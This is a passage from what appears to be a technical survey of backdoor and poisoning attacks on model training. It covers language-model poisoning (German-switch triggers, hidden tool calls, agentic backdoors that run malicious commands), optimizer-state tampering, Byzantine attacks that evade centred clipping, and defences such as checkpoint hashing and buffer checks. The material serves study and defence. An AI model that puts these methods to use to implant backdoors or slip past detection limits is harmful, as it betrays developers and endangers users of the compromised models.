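A second experiment resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and loaded the saved optimizer state along with the weights. An attacker who tampers only with the optimizer state would exploit the same kind of restart, but this experiment poisoned the data and left the state unaltered. The backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German after the trigger. After four batches of entirely poisoned text, attack success was high whether the checkpoint came from a quarter of the way through training, the middle or near the end.

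Four updates in the right direction can therefore create a backdoor in a large model, which makes it more plausible that a push lasting a few dozen steps could too. But training computed each of the four gradients from the weights at that step, which an attacker who changes only the optimizer state can't arrange.

More recent experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to implant hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when those examples made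 up 49% of the data. Success was common with about 1,000 or more.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a more ambitious attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text and knows nothing about the model's design, its optimizer or its later training. The documents state in ordinary prose that a certain trigger calls for a malicious command. The developer then trains the model on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The attacker wants the model to run the malicious command whenever the trigger appears.

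When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the model with 4 billion weights ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. These figures overstate how often a single attempt succeeds. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%.

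Success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, although all three models were trained on the same amount of text and poison. The backdoor lasted through three stages of clean training, while the German backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared after brief simulated safety training.

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Adding clean examples to the training data made the backdoor stronger in several experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), although one would expect them to dilute the poison. In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then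 read 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never misread unpatched digits as 7s.

A larger experiment used 5,000 number lists that a language model had written under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them mentioned the name Michael. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

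Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so these examples alone don't show which of the two should produce the unusual answer. A simplified version assigns one number to the task and one to the trigger, and the two must add up to 1 on poisoned examples. Training tends to produce small weights, and the smallest solution is 0.5 for each. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and require a total of 0. Adding them changes the numbers to 0 for the task and 1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone sets off the behaviour.

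Clean training after a state-only attack might have a similar effect. If the edit changed both ordinary and triggered answers, clean gradients would oppose the change to ordinary answers and could leave a more selective backdoor. No experiment has tested this, and Zhan and colleagues' results for backdoors that acted on nearly all inputs suggest that clean data may more often remove the whole edit.

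### Choosing among genuine examples

An attacker can also leave every example genuine and choose which ones the model sees. The optimizer uses only the average gradient of a batch, and quite different batches can have similar averages. Shumailov and colleagues exploited this on CIFAR-10. Their attack calculates the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would produce, then draws many random sets of genuine images and gives the model the set whose gradient is closest. An attacker who can't access the model trains a stand-in on the same batches and uses the stand-in's gradients.

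The researchers trained an image classifier, VGG16, normally for ten epochs and then gave it ten of the chosen batches. They tried two triggers that altered the image by the same amount. One was a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines near the top. The table gives the attack success rates, with standard deviations across the target labels.

| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
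|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, no attack | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Images with the trigger and wrong labels | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Chosen genuine images, flag, access to the model | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Chosen genuine images, flag, no access | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| Chosen genuine images, white lines, access to the model | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 25.0% ± 3.8 | 21.8% ± 4.5 |
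| Chosen genuine images, white lines, no access | 17.6% ± 3.7 | 16.6% ± 4.8 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |

The highest success rate, 91%, required access to the model, the flag trigger and small batches. Large batches are harder to imitate because there are many more combinations to search. Success also varied widely between target labels. The attack did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, which was 78% to 83% with the flag trigger and 80% to 82% without an attack.

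The choice of trigger mattered more than access to the model. Models under attack mislabelled about 80% of images with the flag but only 31% to 41% of images with the white lines. Shumailov and colleagues find that their method lets the attacker choose which mistake a model makes on inputs unlike its training data. A trigger that confuses the model more would then give the attacker more mistakes to control.

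The method also depends on what the genuine data contains. Its justification assumes that genuine gradients vary in every direction, so that some mixture of them can approximate the poisoned gradient. This assumption fails for the toy classifier, because no genuine picture produces a gradient for the corner pixel's weight. Choosing among those pictures could never raise that weight, but adding a mislabelled picture with a white corner or changing the momentum buffer could.

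### Backdoors through data augmentation

Many training programs randomly alter images, for example by rotating or blurring them, so that the model generalizes better. This step is called data augmentation, and developers often use other people's code for it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents three attacks hidden in such code. The attacker sees individual training examples but not the model.

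In the simplest attack, the random change itself is the trigger. The code rotates some images by 45 degrees and gives them the attacker's chosen label. On CIFAR-10, the model gave this label to all rotated test images, and its clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. With inverted colours as the trigger, the attack worked on 99.0% of images.

The second attack uses an image generator that adds the trigger to some of the pictures it produces. Each of these pictures keeps the label of the image it came from.

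The third attack extends the method of Shumailov and colleagues, which searches for a suitable set of genuine images. In this version, the code adjusts the strength and mixture of the random changes until the batch's gradient resembles a poisoned one. Because these settings are continuous, the code can optimize them with gradient descent, which is more efficient than random search. Rance and colleagues report that this attack clearly outperformed the original method on CIFAR-10. Every altered image keeps its correct label and looks like an ordinary augmented image.

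### How poisoned data builds up in the momentum buffer

All of these attacks reach the weights through the optimizer. If k successive batches each add the same poisoned gradient g, the poisoned part of the buffer grows to

(1 − μᵏ)/(1 − μ) · g

At μ = 0.9, ten consecutive poisoned batches with the same gradient contribute 6.5 times that gradient to the momentum. Clean gradients add to the momentum separately and don't change this contribution, because the momentum equation is linear.

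On a flat loss, each gradient eventually moves the weights by −ηg/(1 − μ), or −10ηg at μ = 0.9, no matter when it arrives. Ten gradients therefore move them by −100ηg in any order. The difference is in how much of that movement takes place after the last poisoned batch, when the data is clean again:

| Successive poisoned batches | Poisoned part of the buffer afterwards | Total movement of the weights | Share of the movement still to come |
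|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 g | −10 ηg | 90% |
| 4 | 3.4 g | −40 ηg | 77% |
| 10 | 6.5 g | −100 ηg | 59% |
| 100 | 10 g | −1,000 ηg | 9% |

A short burst of poisoned data has most of its effect through the momentum buffer, after the data is gone. If a checkpoint were saved right after the burst, its buffer would contain gradients from the poisoned data, even though nobody had altered the file.

When poisoned documents are spread thinly through training, the momentum buffer hardly accumulates their effect. In a run of 143,000 steps, the length of the Pythia runs, 250 poisoned documents would arrive at a rate of about one every 570 steps. By the time each one arrives, momentum with μ = 0.9 retains practically nothing of the previous one, so the backdoor has to build up in the weights instead.

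The order of the examples matters when the loss is curved. Shumailov and colleagues expand the effect of one epoch in powers of the learning rate. The first term, −η times the sum of the batch gradients, is the same in any order. Order first affects the next term, which has a factor of η² and multiplies the curvature of each batch's loss by the gradients of the batches before it.

The order of the batches can change the final weight, even with only two batches and one weight. Suppose batch A has a constant gradient of 1, batch B has a gradient equal to the weight, and the learning rate η is 0.1, with no momentum. Starting from 10, the weight goes to 9.9 and then 8.91 if A comes first, or to 9 and then 8.9 if B comes first. The difference of 0.01 is η² times the curvature of B's loss (1) times the gradient of A (1).

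Such differences can add up. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole CIFAR-10 batches without changing their contents, test accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When they regrouped the examples so that each batch contained images of similar difficulty, accuracy soon fell to about chance. Attacking only the tenth epoch still left accuracy about three percentage points lower at epoch 100.

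These attacks only damaged the model. To implant a backdoor, the attacker had to repeat some examples and leave out others, which also changes the first term. Controlling only the order of examples is much weaker than controlling which examples appear.

Timing also matters because clean training can undo earlier pushes. In the one-weight example with h = 1, a push has practically vanished after 100 steps, so ten pushes in a row add up but pushes 100 steps apart don't. In a nearly flat direction, the spacing makes little difference.

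Souly and colleagues tested where to place poisoned examples in the data when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained the trigger. Spreading the examples evenly worked best. Placing them all at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Placing them all at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean data that followed removed the backdoor. Yet 20 examples could create a backdoor at the beginning but not at the end. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but suspect that the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point where the backdoor was harder to learn.

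Poisoned data placed near the end of training was also ineffective when the learning rate fell steadily, and a state-only attack at that stage faces the same problem. But data poisoning is less sensitive to the learning rate. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5. Under the formula for a state-only attack, the change to the buffer would have to be 16 times as large.

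### Does the optimizer matter?

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) compared SGD and Adam directly. They fine-tuned an image classifier on poisoned data, then trained a smaller model to imitate it and checked whether the backdoor carried over.

| Dataset and optimizer | Attack success rate, poisoned model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success rate, imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 99.9% | 87.2% | 97.4% |
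| CIFAR-10, Adam | 99.1% | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet-50, SGD | 99.8% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| ImageNet-50, Adam | 99.5% | 69.5% | 76.3% |

They conclude that the optimizer has only a minor influence. But they assumed an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process, and they gave Adam a learning rate 100 times smaller than SGD's so that the steps would be of similar size. The comparison therefore shows that both optimizers can implant the backdoor with suitable settings, but not how the same poisoned data would fare under a developer's usual settings for each. The learning rate mattered far more. Raising SGD's rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 left the poisoned model's attack success rate at 100% but reduced the imitating model's from 97.4% to 3.6%.

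Poisoned data also changes Adam's average of squared gradients, s. If the clean gradients for a weight have a mean square of a, the poisoned ones b, and a share ε of the data is poisoned, s settles at about

(1 − ε) a + ε b

With a poison share of ε = 0.001 and poisoned gradients ten times as large as clean ones, s rises by about 10% and the steps shrink by about 5%. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, include this proportional shift in a model of how poison degrades a language model. In their analysis, dividing by √s changes the path the weights take but not where they would end up with unlimited training. The path still matters because real training stops earlier. They assume without proof that Adam's momentum only speeds up training by a factor of 1/(1 − β₁), which would mean it doesn't affect how the damage grows with the share of poison.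 They measure the loss of quality on clean text, not attack success, so the theory bears only indirectly on backdoors.

Adam can matter more for weights that clean data rarely uses, such as the corner pixel's weight. After long clean training, both of Adam's averages for that weight, m and s, are zero. A single poisoned gradient of size G raises m to 0.1 G and √s to about 0.032 G, so the first step is about 3.2η however large G is. The following steps bring the total to about 32η. Ten such gradients thousands of steps apart would move the weight by about 320η, but ten in a row would move it by only about 114η, because s builds up. With plain momentum, the weight would move by 100ηG in either case.

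The Adam optimizer, commonly used to train language models, might explain a puzzle in the Pythia experiments. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each poisoned batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Under Adam, a batch with more poison produces a larger gradient but not a proportionally larger step, so spreading the poison over more batches would use it more efficiently.

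### Three attacks compared

Few experiments test more than one of these attacks, so the success rates in the table come from different models and tasks. The comparison excludes attacks through the code that computes the loss because they need control of the training software.

| | Data-only attack with poisoned examples | Attack that chooses among genuine examples | State-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
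| Access needed | Adding examples to the training data, for instance by publishing text online | Control of the software or storage that supplies the batches | Writing to a saved checkpoint from which someone later resumes training |
| Knowledge of the weights | None | None, but access to the model usually raises success | The current weights or a close approximation, and the learning rate |
| Evidence left behind | Poisoned examples in the dataset, and a backdoor in the weights | Genuine data in unusual batches, and a backdoor in the weights | An altered buffer before the restart, and a backdoor in the weights soon after |
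| Demonstrated success | 250 documents were enough in models of up to 13 billion weights (Souly and colleagues); 99.7% on CIFAR-10 (Shumailov and colleagues) | 49% to 91% with the flag trigger and 16% to 34% with the white lines (Shumailov and colleagues) | No published experiment |
| Persistence | From almost none to nearly complete, depending on the backdoor and the later training | Unknown, because the chosen batches came at the end of training | Unknown; it should depend on how strongly clean gradients oppose the edit |

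## Can momentum protect training instead?

Momentum can help protect training that many workers share. Averaging each worker's gradients over time exposes small, steady biases that don't stand out in any single round. This works best when the same workers are malicious throughout and the honest ones have similar data. Researchers have found a way around the best-known version of this defense. Most of the evidence concerns attacks that make the whole model worse, not backdoors.

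### Small biases that add up

In the simplest form of distributed training, each worker sends the server a gradient from its own batch, and the server averages these gradients. One Byzantine worker can move the weights anywhere by sending a large enough vector. Many servers therefore replace the average with a robust rule. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging, and Krum picks the gradient closest to most of the others.

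These rules limit what a malicious worker can do in one round. But honest gradients vary from batch to batch, so a malicious gradient can pass as an honest one. Suppose the honest gradients for one weight average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If a malicious worker always sends 0.5, its value is only half a standard deviation below the average, and if the noise follows a bell curve, about 31% of honest workers send something lower. No check on a single round could reject the malicious value without also rejecting many honest ones.

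Over many rounds, the honest workers' errors mostly cancel, but the bias does not. If a fifth of the workers send 0.5 and the server averages, the combined gradient is 0.9 instead of 1 in every round. With η = 0.1 and a flat loss, the weight drifts by 0.01 per step, or by 10 after 1,000 steps. If the loss has curvature h, the drift stops once the clean gradient balances the bias, at a distance of 0.1/h from the minimum, which is 0.1 for h = 1 and 100 for h = 0.001.

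Researchers call this a time-coupled attack. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the malicious workers all send the honest average shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation in each weight. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested whether the accumulation causes the damage. They alternated the sign of the shift from round to round, keeping each message as far from the honest average as before, and training converged normally.

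### Why a rule without memory can't stop them

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every rule that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds. For any such rule there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least an amount of order

δσ²/c

Here δ is the share of malicious workers (not a change to the buffer, as in earlier sections), σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and c is the smallest curvature of the loss (the strong-convexity constant, written μ in the paper). More rounds do not remove this error, and a flatter loss makes it larger.

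The proof uses a single weight x and describes two situations in which the server receives the same messages but should move x to different values.

In situation A, every worker is honest. A worker's gradient is usually cx, but with a small probability p it is cx − σ/√p. These rare values lower the average gradient to cx − σ√p, so the optimum is at σ√p/c. The variance stays within σ² because the large deviations are rare.

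In situation B, the optimum is at 0 and every honest gradient is exactly cx. In each round, some malicious workers send the rare value from A, matching the number of workers that would have drawn it by chance in A.

Karimireddy and colleagues set p to δ/6, so the average number of workers with the rare value is a sixth of the number the attacker controls. With enough workers, there is at least a 50% chance that the attacker can match the required number in every round. The server then cannot determine whether its target should be 0 or σ√p/c, so its error must be of order δσ²/c in at least one of the two cases.

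For example, suppose 24 of 240 workers are malicious, with σ = 1 and c = 1. In a typical round, four workers send x − 7.75 and the other 236 send x. The optimum is at 0.13 if the four are honest and at 0 if they are malicious.

In A, the unusual values come from different workers each round, while in B they always come from the same 24. A server that tracks each worker over time can notice this difference. This works only if the malicious workers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could be malicious in each round, the bound would also apply to methods with memory.

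### Averaging each worker's gradients

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each honest worker keeps a momentum buffer mᵢ, in the scaled form that averages past gradients, and sends it instead of its latest gradient. The server applies a robust rule to the buffers and uses the result to update the weights. Averaging partly cancels independent noise in each buffer but does not shrink a constant bias. The noise's standard deviation eventually falls to √((1 − μ)/(1 + μ)) of its original size, which is 23% at μ = 0.9 and 7% at μ = 0.99.

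In the example above, the malicious worker's bias was half a standard deviation. The table gives that bias relative to the noise left in the honest workers' buffers, assuming all buffers start empty and the true gradient stays constant.

| Momentum coefficient μ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
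| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

A value seven standard deviations from the rest is easy to spot. A malicious worker can ignore the momentum formula and send any vector, but to stay as well hidden at μ = 0.99 as before, it would have to cut its bias from 0.5 to about 0.035. Worker momentum therefore weakens hidden attacks even when it doesn't identify the attacker.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that worker momentum removes the permanent error if the server uses a suitable robust rule and all workers draw from the same data. Over T rounds with n workers, the average squared length of the gradient then shrinks in proportion to

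√(σ²/T · (1/n + δ))

With 25 workers, raising δ from 0 to 20% increases the bracketed term from 0.04 to 0.24, so training needs about six times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The proof also requires μ to move closer to 1 and the learning rate to fall as T grows.

This kind of averaging works only if the momentum buffers persist from one round to the next. They didn't persist in Lachnit and Karame's federated experiments, so the averaging can't explain the shorter backdoor lifespans there.

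### Clipping around the previous aggregate

Worker momentum still needs a robust rule at the server, and median-like rules can discard honest gradients that are in the minority. When Karimireddy and colleagues trained on handwritten digits with half the examples from one class and a quarter from another, several such rules reached only 75% accuracy without any attacker, because the model learned just those two classes.

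They proposed centred clipping, which keeps every message but limits its influence. The server stores the previous round's aggregate, v, and computes the new one as

v(t+1) = v(t) + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − v(t)) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v(t)‖)

The server leaves a message unchanged if it lies within a distance τ of the old aggregate and otherwise pulls it back to that distance. Suppose the old aggregate is (1, 0), τ is 1 and one of 25 workers sends (1, 10). The server treats the message as (1, 1), so the message moves the aggregate by 0.04 instead of 0.4.

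Tests of worker momentum and centred clipping used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with 25 workers. Five workers were malicious in the attacks using small hidden shifts, corrupted gradients and wrong labels. In a fourth attack, 11 malicious workers sent a small negative multiple of the honest workers' average. Momentum generally improved accuracy under all five robust rules tested, and larger momentum values made training more stable. Centred clipping did best in almost every case and nearly matched training without attackers under the hidden shifts and negative multiples, the two most sophisticated attacks.

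The formal guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious workers, but these tests used 20% and 44%. The good results are therefore evidence only about the four attacks tested, and a different attack could do better.

### An attack on the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack on centred clipping. Centred clipping is strong against attacks that start from the current honest average, because the server measures distance from the previous aggregate instead. But malicious clients can estimate the previous aggregate from the models the server sends out. The clipping also depends only on distance, so a message close enough to the previous aggregate passes unchanged, whatever its direction. A malicious message that gets through also shifts the reference point for the next round.

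The experiments used the same setting of 25 clients, five of them malicious, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data. The table compares test accuracies under the older hidden shifts and the new attack, with τ = 1 for centred clipping.

| Server's rule | Attack | μ = 0 | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | hidden shifts | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| | aimed at the reference point | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
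| Trimmed mean | hidden shifts | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| | aimed at the reference point | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| Geometric median | hidden shifts | 31.9% | 32.3% | 72.3% |
| | aimed at the reference point | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Momentum raised accuracy in every row, including against the new attack. But with centred clipping at μ = 0.99, the setting that had looked safest, the new attack left accuracy 36 points lower than the old one did. Accuracy in this setting fell from 85.1% with one malicious client out of 25 to 79.6% with two and 65.9% with three.

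Momentum also helps the attacker by making the reference point change slowly, so the malicious clients can keep pushing in nearly the same direction. Even for the older attack, the similarity between one round's shift and the next, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.94 without momentum to 0.999 at μ = 0.99.

The clipping distance τ is hard to choose. With μ = 0.99, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy under the new attack from 48.9% to 64.8%. But when clients had different mixes of classes, the smaller distance kept the model from learning CIFAR-10 properly even without attackers.

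Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found a similar problem with clipping gradients to a fixed maximum length. On handwritten digits, with ten honest and three malicious workers, a fixed limit worked when the malicious workers flipped the signs of their gradients but failed when they used wrong labels. They proved that any fixed limit breaks the usual robustness guarantee. Their alternative sets the limit from the current gradients. With these 13 workers, it shortens the four longest gradients to the length of the fifth longest.

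Özfatura and colleagues propose a fix that makes the reference point harder to predict. The server divides the clients into groups, clips each group's average in turn, and updates the reference after each group. At μ = 0.9, this brought accuracy close to the level without attackers. The tests used only the attacks already described, so they don't show how well the new rule would work against an attack designed for it.

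### How much smoothing is best?

Newer work suggests that more momentum is not always safer. Muon, an optimizer that has become popular for language models, keeps a momentum buffer for each weight matrix and rescales the buffer before each step so that the step is about equally large in all directions within the matrix. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combined Muon with worker momentum and an approximate geometric median at the server.

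The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them malicious. The honest workers had very different mixes of classes. In the attack below, the malicious workers adjusted their messages in every round based on the honest workers' messages. The comparison with SGD uses the same worker momentum and server rule.

| Momentum coefficient μ | Muon, no attack | Muon, attack | SGD, no attack | SGD, attack |
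|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 78.3% | 51.0% | 17.8% | 15.1% |
| 0.9 | 88.0% | 74.0% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| 0.7 | 88.2% | 82.7% | 50.6% | 33.9% |
| 0 | 75.5% | 73.4% | 47.1% | 40.9% |

Muon's accuracy under attack was highest with moderate momentum, but the attack lowered accuracy by only 2 points without momentum, compared with 5.5 at μ = 0.7, 14 at 0.9 and 27 at 0.97. At μ = 0.7, momentum improved accuracy by 12.7 points without an attack and 9.3 with one, so its benefit under attack may come from better training in general rather than from protection. With SGD, accuracy under attack was highest without momentum. Comparisons between runs with and without an attack are approximate because the attacked runs had 20 honest workers and the others had 25.

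This pattern differs from that of Karimireddy and colleagues, whose results grew more stable with larger momentum. One likely reason is that their workers all drew data from the same distribution, so the differences between honest gradients were random and averaged out over time. When one worker has mostly pictures of cats and another mostly pictures of trucks, their gradients differ in the same way in every round, and averaging over time makes honest workers stand out from each other too. Malinovsky and colleagues prove a bound in which momentum shrinks the random noise but leaves an error from these lasting differences. In a test with eight malicious workers and a simpler attack, Muon's accuracy was 69.1% with very uneven data and 90.1% with nearly even data.

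The short training time may also have hurt results at the highest setting, μ = 0.97, where a buffer needs about 76 of the 500 rounds to replace 90% of its contents. Reducing momentum during training might avoid having to choose one value. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) tried three such schedules on a text dataset. All three reduced swings in accuracy late in training and mostly raised late accuracy under attack.

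None of these settings guarantees safety. In another experiment by Malinovsky and colleagues, the attacker tested four candidate messages against the server's rule in each round and sent the most damaging one. Muon's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, even though the honest workers used momentum of 0.9. When the server used averaging instead of the geometric median, accuracy fell to 10.0%, the level of random guessing.

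### What carries over to backdoors

These attacks aim to lower the model's accuracy, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoors as a separate problem. A defence that keeps clean accuracy high might not stop a backdoor, because a good backdoor doesn't lower clean accuracy much.

Small hidden shifts can still implant backdoors. In another experiment in *A Little Is Enough*, 12 of 51 workers trained on images with a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner but kept their updates close to the honest average. Under each of three robust rules, the model gave the attacker's label to more than 80% of images with the square. In a variant that targeted a few specific images, clean accuracy fell by less than 1% on handwritten digits and by up to 9% on CIFAR-10.

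Worker momentum should make such an attack harder, since a backdoor also needs pushes in a consistent direction. But those pushes may be smaller than the ones needed to attack the whole model. Clean gradients don't oppose movement in flat directions, so an attacker could shrink the bias until it is indistinguishable from noise and apply it for longer. Uneven data also helps the attacker, because a worker that consistently differs from the others could be honest and have unusual data.

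A tampered buffer is a different threat, since every worker may be honest. With worker momentum, an honest worker whose stored buffer someone has altered sends contaminated messages until the change fades. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studied nearly the same situation, in which workers switch between malicious and honest. Once a worker is honest again, its buffer takes about 1/(1 − μ) rounds to recover, or 100 rounds at μ = 0.99. With three workers, an attacker who controlled only one at a time but moved to another about every 33 rounds could keep all three contaminated. Altering the saved buffers of most workers at once would also leave a robust rule without a majority of clean messages until the buffers recovered.

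Centred clipping stores a reference point, which is another vector that someone could alter. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a single clipping step per round is enough only if the reference starts near the honest average. Each round moves the reference by at most τ, so one that starts 100τ away needs about 100 rounds to return. An ordinary momentum buffer with μ = 0.9 would lose 90% of the same error in 22 steps. By this calculation, centred clipping, which is meant to limit malicious workers, would make tampering with the server's saved state last longer, though no experiment has tested this.

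## How could tampering with the optimizer state be caught?

The simplest way to catch tampering is to check the whole checkpoint, including the optimizer state, against a hash recorded when the training program saved it. Without such a hash, the owner can check whether untampered training could have produced the stored values, but this exposes only large changes. The owner can also discard the optimizer state before resuming training. Published methods for verifying training mostly examine weights, gradients or the signals between machines, and cover the optimizer state only partly or not at all.

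### Hashing the whole checkpoint

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the string. If an attacker alters only the optimizer state, a hash of the weights will still match, and tests of the saved model will not find a backdoor, because one could form only after training resumes.

The hash therefore has to cover everything that affects the next update: the weights, the momentum buffer or Adam's two averages, the step counter, and stored settings such as the learning rate. A single hash should cover all of these, because with separate hashes, a genuine optimizer state from a different step of the same run could pass the check.

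If the hash is stored next to the checkpoint, anyone who can rewrite the checkpoint can replace the hash too. To prevent this, the owner can keep the hash in a log that the storage system can't change, or the training machine can sign it with a private key that never leaves that machine. Both methods show only that the file hasn't changed since the machine hashed it. An attacker who controls the training program could alter the buffer before the program hashes it, and the file would still pass the check.

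Model-signing tools typically hash each file in a folder and sign the list of hashes. The signature covers the optimizer state only if its file was in the folder. Developers usually publish a model without its optimizer state, so a valid signature on a released model doesn't rule out tampering with a checkpoint from the middle of training.

Some checkpoint formats can also contain code that runs when software loads the file. Anyone who can alter such a file has more direct attacks than changing the momentum. Formats that store only numbers remove the danger of hidden code, but a tampered momentum buffer would still load normally because it contains only numbers.

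### Could honest training have produced these values?

An owner without a trusted hash can still use the update rules to work out which stored values are possible. The two checks below are calculations that have not been tested as defences.

The first applies to ordinary momentum when training clips every gradient to a length of at most C. Write g₀ for the latest gradient, g₁ for the one before it, and so on. If the buffer started empty, it is

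v = g₀ + μ g₁ + μ² g₂ + …

No gradient is longer than C, so the length of v can't exceed

C (1 + μ + μ² + …) = C/(1 − μ)

At μ = 0.9, the limit on the buffer's length is 10C. On a flat loss, the buffer moves the weights by a total of 9η times its length, so a buffer that passes the check can move them by at most 90ηC. If the untampered buffer was also at the limit and pointed the opposite way, the tampered run could end up as far as 180ηC from the untampered one.

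Weight decay can raise the limit. PyTorch's SGD adds the decay term to the gradient after clipping, so the term enters the buffer. If λ is the decay coefficient and W is the largest norm the weight vector has had, the limit becomes (C + λW)/(1 − μ). With C = 1, λ = 0.0005 and W = 60, it rises from 10 to 10.3. Without clipping, the buffer has no fixed limit.

Untampered buffers are usually well below the limit because successive gradients point in different directions. If the gradients were independent and all of length C, the buffer would typically be about 2.3C long. An owner could therefore compare the buffer with those in earlier checkpoints and investigate any sudden increase, though this could cause false alarms.

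A limit on the buffer's total length also doesn't restrict which entries contribute to it. In the toy classifier, the attacker sets the corner pixel's buffer entry to −5, which is within the limit if C is 1. But that entry is exactly zero in every honest checkpoint, so comparing individual entries would expose the change.

The second check applies to Adam and uses the fact that both averages come from the same gradients. For one weight, after a long run,

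m = (1 − β₁)(g₀ + β₁ g₁ + β₁² g₂ + …)

s = (1 − β₂)(g₀² + β₂ g₁² + β₂² g₂² + …)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Splitting each term β₁ᵏgₖ into (β₁/√β₂)ᵏ and (√β₂)ᵏgₖ and applying the inequality gives

|m|/√s ≤ (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 7.3, and no sequence of real gradients can push the ratio above it. A steady gradient gives a ratio of 1, and random gradients that average zero typically give about 0.23. Only gradients that have grown by about 11% at every step for a long time come close to the limit. If s is zero, m must be zero too.

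This check limits the push directly, because Adam's updates depend on the same ratio, m/√v. A value of m that passes can move its weight by at most about 65η in total. With β₂ = 0.95, the limit on the ratio falls to about 1.2.

The table applies both checks to an edit that moves each of ResNet-20's 270,000 weights by 0.005. Garg and colleagues reached a 91% attack success rate with direct edits within that limit. The table's figures assume that C is 1, the honest buffer is small, and the push doesn't change the gradients.

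| Optimizer | Learning rate | Value the edit needs | Largest honest value | Does the check reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, μ = 0.9 | 0.1 | buffer length 2.9 | 10 | no |
| | 0.01 | buffer length 29 | 10 | yes |
| | 0.001 | buffer length 289 | 10 | yes |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 0.001 | ratio 0.56 | 7.3 | no |
| | 0.0001 | ratio 5.6 | 7.3 | no |
| | 0.00001 | ratio 56 | 7.3 | yes |

The checks are most useful at low learning rates, as in fine-tuning, because the attacker then needs the largest change to the stored values. At high learning rates, untampered training could also produce values large enough to make the edit. An attacker who knows the limits can stay within them, so the checks restrict the size of an attack but can't rule one out.

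The ratio check is also weak against changes to s. Dividing s by 100 would raise a typical ratio from 0.23 to 2.3, which the check still allows, and multiplying s by 100 would lower the ratio.

### Discarding the optimizer state

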